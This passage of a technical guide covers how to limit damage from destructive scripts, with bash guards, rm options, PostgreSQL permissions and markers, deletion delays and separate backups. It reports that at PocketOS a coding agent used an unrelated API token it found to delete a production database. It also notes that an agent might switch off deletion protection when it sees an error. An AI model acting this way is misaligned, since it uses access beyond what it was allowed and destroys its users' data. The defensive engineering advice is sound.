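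YoloFS would be more useful here if the agent also ran the script without naming a folder. The list would then show thousands of unexpected deletions, while the real files stayed intact. This would make YoloFS convenient for testing scripts under a second configuration, as long as they affect only local files. It would not stop a command that deletes tables on a remote database server, and somebody would still have to think of leaving out the folder.

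## Limiting the damage from hazards nobody found

Some hazards will get past reviewers, static analysis and tests, and the loss then depends on what the code can destroy. The easiest protection to add is a check next to the destructive line. Restricting credentials, limiting deletions and keeping backups take more work, but they still help when the code lacks that check.

### Stopping a script before it deletes

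Bash has two common ways to make a script fail closed when a value is missing. `set -u` turns on the `-u` option for the whole script, while `${DIR:?}`, which ShellCheck recommends for deletion lines, protects one use of one variable. They differ when the variable is set but empty:

| Value of `DIR` | `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` | The same line after `set -u` | `rm -rf "${DIR:?}"/*` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unset | Deletes from the top of the disk | Stops | Stops |
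| Empty | Deletes from the top of the disk | Deletes from the top of the disk | Stops |
| `/` | Deletes from the top of the disk | Deletes from the top of the disk | Deletes from the top of the disk |
| Somebody else's folder | Empties that folder | Empties that folder | Empties that folder |

GNU's own tests for Bash require `-u` to let an empty variable through.

`${DIR:?}` costs a few characters. `set -u` can cost more, because it also stops correct scripts that leave optional variables unset, and Greg's Wiki's *What are the advantages and disadvantages of using set -u* warns that it is not always safe to add to an existing script. For example, a backup script might shut down a database, copy its files and start it again. If `-u` stops the script during the copy, the database stays off. It is better to check everything before the script changes anything:

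```
: "${BUILD_DIR:?}" "${DATABASE_URL:?}"    # stop here if either is missing
```

The `:` command does nothing, but the shell has to fill in its arguments first, which triggers the check.

`:?` also catches some problems other than a forgotten setting. If the Mythic Society's command had used `${1:?}` instead of `$1`, the outer shell would have stopped with an error before starting `find`. In the Kyoto illustration, `${LOG_DIR:?}` in the new version would have stopped the shell as it ran the mixture of old and new text.

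It can fail if it is in the wrong place, though:

```
target="$(echo "${APP_DIR:?}/cache")"
rm -rf "$target"/*
```

The `$( )` starts a separate copy of the shell. If `APP_DIR` is unset, the error stops only that copy, so `target` is empty and the main script continues and deletes `/*`. The check belongs on the deletion line itself, as `"${target:?}"/*`.

### What the safeguard in `rm` covers

GNU's *Treating / specially* illustrates the protection of the root folder with `rm -rf / tmp/junk`, where a stray space turns one path into two. `rm` receives `/` as an argument and rejects it. As with the Steam line, `/*` gets past this protection because `rm` receives the names of the folders inside `/` rather than `/` itself.

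The `--one-file-system` option makes `rm` skip any folder on a different file system from the folder named in the command. GNU suggests it for people who delete a disposable build folder and forget that they have attached `/home` inside it. It would probably have protected the Windows drives under `/mnt` at the Mythic Society and the backups on keyvin's external drive. The option is easy to add, but it does not protect files on the same file system, which on many personal computers includes the home folder.

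### Checking that a database is disposable

The earlier sketch of a disposable marker, which guards against a valid address for the wrong database, left open where to keep the marker. In PostgreSQL, a setting attached to the database works well. Someone adds it once, when creating the test database:

```
ALTER DATABASE shop_test SET app.disposable = 'yes';
```

The test suite's clean-up step then reads it over the same connection that it will use for the deletion:

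```
def reset(db):
    row = db.execute(
        "SELECT current_setting('app.disposable', true)").fetchone()
    if row[0] != "yes":
        raise SystemExit("Not marked as disposable: refusing to reset")
    db.execute("DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE")
    db.execute("CREATE SCHEMA public")
```

If the setting is missing, `row[0]` holds no value and the program stops with an error. This happens when someone pastes a production address into the wrong file. The main drawback is that it also happens with a new test database that nobody has marked yet.

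PostgreSQL keeps the setting outside the tables, so the reset does not delete it. Creating a new database with this one as a template does not copy the setting, so production cannot acquire the marker by accident that way. Restoring a disk image of the whole server does copy it. The check protects only code that calls `reset`. Prisma emptied the Supabase database with its own commands, so no function in the project's tests would have stopped it.

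### Limits outside the code

The remaining limits belong to the database, the hosting company or the backup system:

| Limit | Trigger conditions it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A credential that cannot delete | A production address in the wrong place | Another credential for migrations and clean-up jobs |
| Separate accounts for test and production | A production address or state file in a test environment | Two sets of users, settings and bills |
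| Deletion protection, which blocks a deletion until someone switches it off | A state file that lists the live system | An extra step for every intended deletion |
| Delayed deletion, which keeps the data recoverable for a fixed time | Any condition that makes code delete a whole database or disk through the hosting company | Storage during the delay |
| A dry run, which lists what a command would do without doing it | Any condition already present when somebody reads the list | That person's time, on every run |
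| Backups that the same credential cannot reach | Any condition, including ones nobody thought of | Storage, and regular practice at restoring |

In PostgreSQL, a team might give its web shop this account:

```
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO shop_app;
```

`shop_app` can read, add and change rows, but PostgreSQL rejects its attempts to delete rows or drop tables. A connection string usually includes the user name, so a test suite that picked up the shop's production string would connect as `shop_app` and fail at its first `DROP`. But `shop_app` can still overwrite data with a statement like `UPDATE customers SET credit = 0`, which wipes out every balance. The double refund described earlier also requires only permission to change rows.

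Separate accounts fail when someone leaves a production credential where test code or an agent can read it. They also take discipline to maintain, because an engineer who often switches between accounts will be tempted to create one login that works in both.

Deletion protection was evidently off for the DataTalks.Club database. With it on, AWS would have rejected the deletion, although `terraform destroy` could still have removed unprotected servers. The protection only blocks deletion of the whole database, so `DROP SCHEMA` can still empty it. A credential that allows deleting a database often also allows turning off its protection, and an agent might do that as soon as it sees the error.

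A delay only helps if somebody notices in time. If a scheduled script deletes a database on Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before most offices open.

Dry runs depend on the environment staying the same between the preview and the real run. Terraform handles part of this by rejecting a saved plan if the state file has changed since the plan was made. It is harder to get people to read the list of planned changes. Grigorev approved `terraform destroy` because the agent's reasoning sounded right, and nobody will check 40,000 file names every night. YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, also depends on the user checking them.

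### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells booking software to car-rental firms. The database was hosted by a company called Railway. The agent carried out the deletion immediately, rather than writing code that passed review and failed later.

The same limits on damage apply in both situations, because Railway's systems did not distinguish between them. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that its API treated the request like any other from a person's command line or an automated script. Suppose a team had approved a script that deletes the disk named in `STAGING_VOLUME`, and somebody later put the production disk's identifier there. With the same token, the script would have sent the same request and had the same result.

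PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day, before the data was recovered. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test copy of the live system. It ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. It found an API token, a password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production volume. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is plausible, but a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence.

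Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that this token covered the whole account, but that Railway also offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment. Crane was therefore wrong that tokens could not be limited at all. However, Abdelwahab describes no token limited to one kind of operation, such as managing web addresses, and concedes that the set-up screens did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging should have prevented the loss, but if Crane needed to manage the live site's addresses, even the narrowest suitable token might have been able to delete the live database.

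The two accounts agree about the missing confirmation. A deletion through Railway's dashboard took effect after 48 hours, while one through the API was immediate. The dashboard could also list pending changes for review. Railway's staff knew about the difference. Eleven days before the PocketOS loss, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported deleting the wrong production volume through the API, and an employee replied that the deletion was permanent.

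Crane asked for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as approval by text message. Without that condition, an agent could answer "are you sure?" as easily as it sent the request. But requiring a person's approval would also stop scheduled scripts until someone responded, so a delay is often more practical.

Crane and Abdelwahab describe the backups differently, but both accounts can be true. Crane wrote that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so both disappeared, leaving a usable copy that was three months old. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. PocketOS had lost access to its recent backups, while Railway still had data it could restore. Railway has not made clear which copy it used.

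The reported recovery times differ because they start at different moments. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still had no answer about recovery and was helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say Railway restored the data within 30 minutes, but Cooper counts from when his team connected with Crane. Leib dates the recovery to Sunday 26 April, while *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces an announcement by Crane dated 27 April. On either date, PocketOS had been without its recent data for about two days.

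The data was apparently recovered in full. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a public incident database, still lists significant data loss and does not mention the recovery, so anyone counting permanent losses from such entries would wrongly include this one.

A reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms that Railway then gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay. The delay did not cover wiping a volume, which has much the same effect for the customer as deleting it. In *Production Data Loss*, posted in May 2026, muckenhammer-create asked for help after accidentally replacing a production volume. The reply was that a deleted volume could be restored for 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped it.

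### Backups that the same mistake cannot reach

Wiping a volume on Railway also deletes its backups. Before the PocketOS loss, a Railway customer, tlonny, asked in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* whether this could be prevented. The customer often wiped test volumes and worried about wiping production by mistake. A routine clean-up script becomes an environment-dependent hazard when the same mistake is possible.

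Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* now recommends three kinds of backup:

| Backup | What it can restore | If somebody deletes the volume or project |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots of the volume | Daily copies for 6 days, weekly for a month, monthly for three months | Does not survive |
| A continuous record of changes | Any moment in roughly the last four weeks | Does not survive |
| Dumps (exported copies) stored elsewhere | The database at the time of each dump | Survives |

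Keeping 28 daily dumps of 10 gigabytes each would cost about $4.20 a month at Railway's price of $0.015 per gigabyte per month. The guide's worked example stores them in the same Railway project as the database, where an account-wide token like the one at PocketOS could presumably reach them too. A team should store the dumps in a separate account, preferably with another company.

The backup job also needs a credential that can add files but not delete or replace them. Otherwise, a fault in the job's clean-up of old dumps could remove every copy. Some services have built-in protections for backups. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a storage product whose backups are independent of the volume and remain usable after it is deleted. Customers can also block deletion of the backups.

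Copies in several places are not enough if one account controls them all. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that copies in another region did not prevent the loss, but a backup with a different company saved the data. According to a note added later, Google Cloud blocked Railway's own account on 20 May 2026 and took the company offline. A Railway customer who kept dumps only on Railway might have been unable to reach them that day.

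Even a well-separated backup may not help with slow corruption. If a faulty job double-pays a few customers each week and nobody notices for four months, every snapshot in Railway's schedule will contain some of the errors. Older dumps would help, though the team would still have to work out which later changes were correct.

A backup can also fail when it is needed, as the Swedish production company Mastiff found in October 2026. It lost the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before the premiere on 22 November, and the broadcaster, TV4, postponed the series to 2027. In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, Gil (2026) relays a newspaper report in which unnamed sources blamed an AI agent with access to the server. After an investigation, TV4 blamed human error and denied that AI was involved, as Priestley (2026) reports in *No,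 AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. On this evidence, the loss should not count as an AI incident, and it is unclear from either account whether any script was at fault.

A working backup would have saved the edit under either explanation of the deletion. TV4's programme director called the failed backup the main problem. The raw footage survived, but months of editing were lost, so a team deciding what to back up should consider how long each item would take to recreate.

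The remedy is to practise restoring backups. Railway's guide recommends regularly restoring the latest dump into a scratch database, comparing each table's row count with production, and recording how long the restore took and how old the dump was. Its example creates the scratch database on the production server and drops it at the end. PostgreSQL refuses to drop the database the command is connected to, which in the example is the live one, but a wrong name could still delete another database on that server. Using a separate server avoids that risk. At PocketOS, a drill that assumed the volume was gone would have shown that the newest copy the company could reach itself was three months old.
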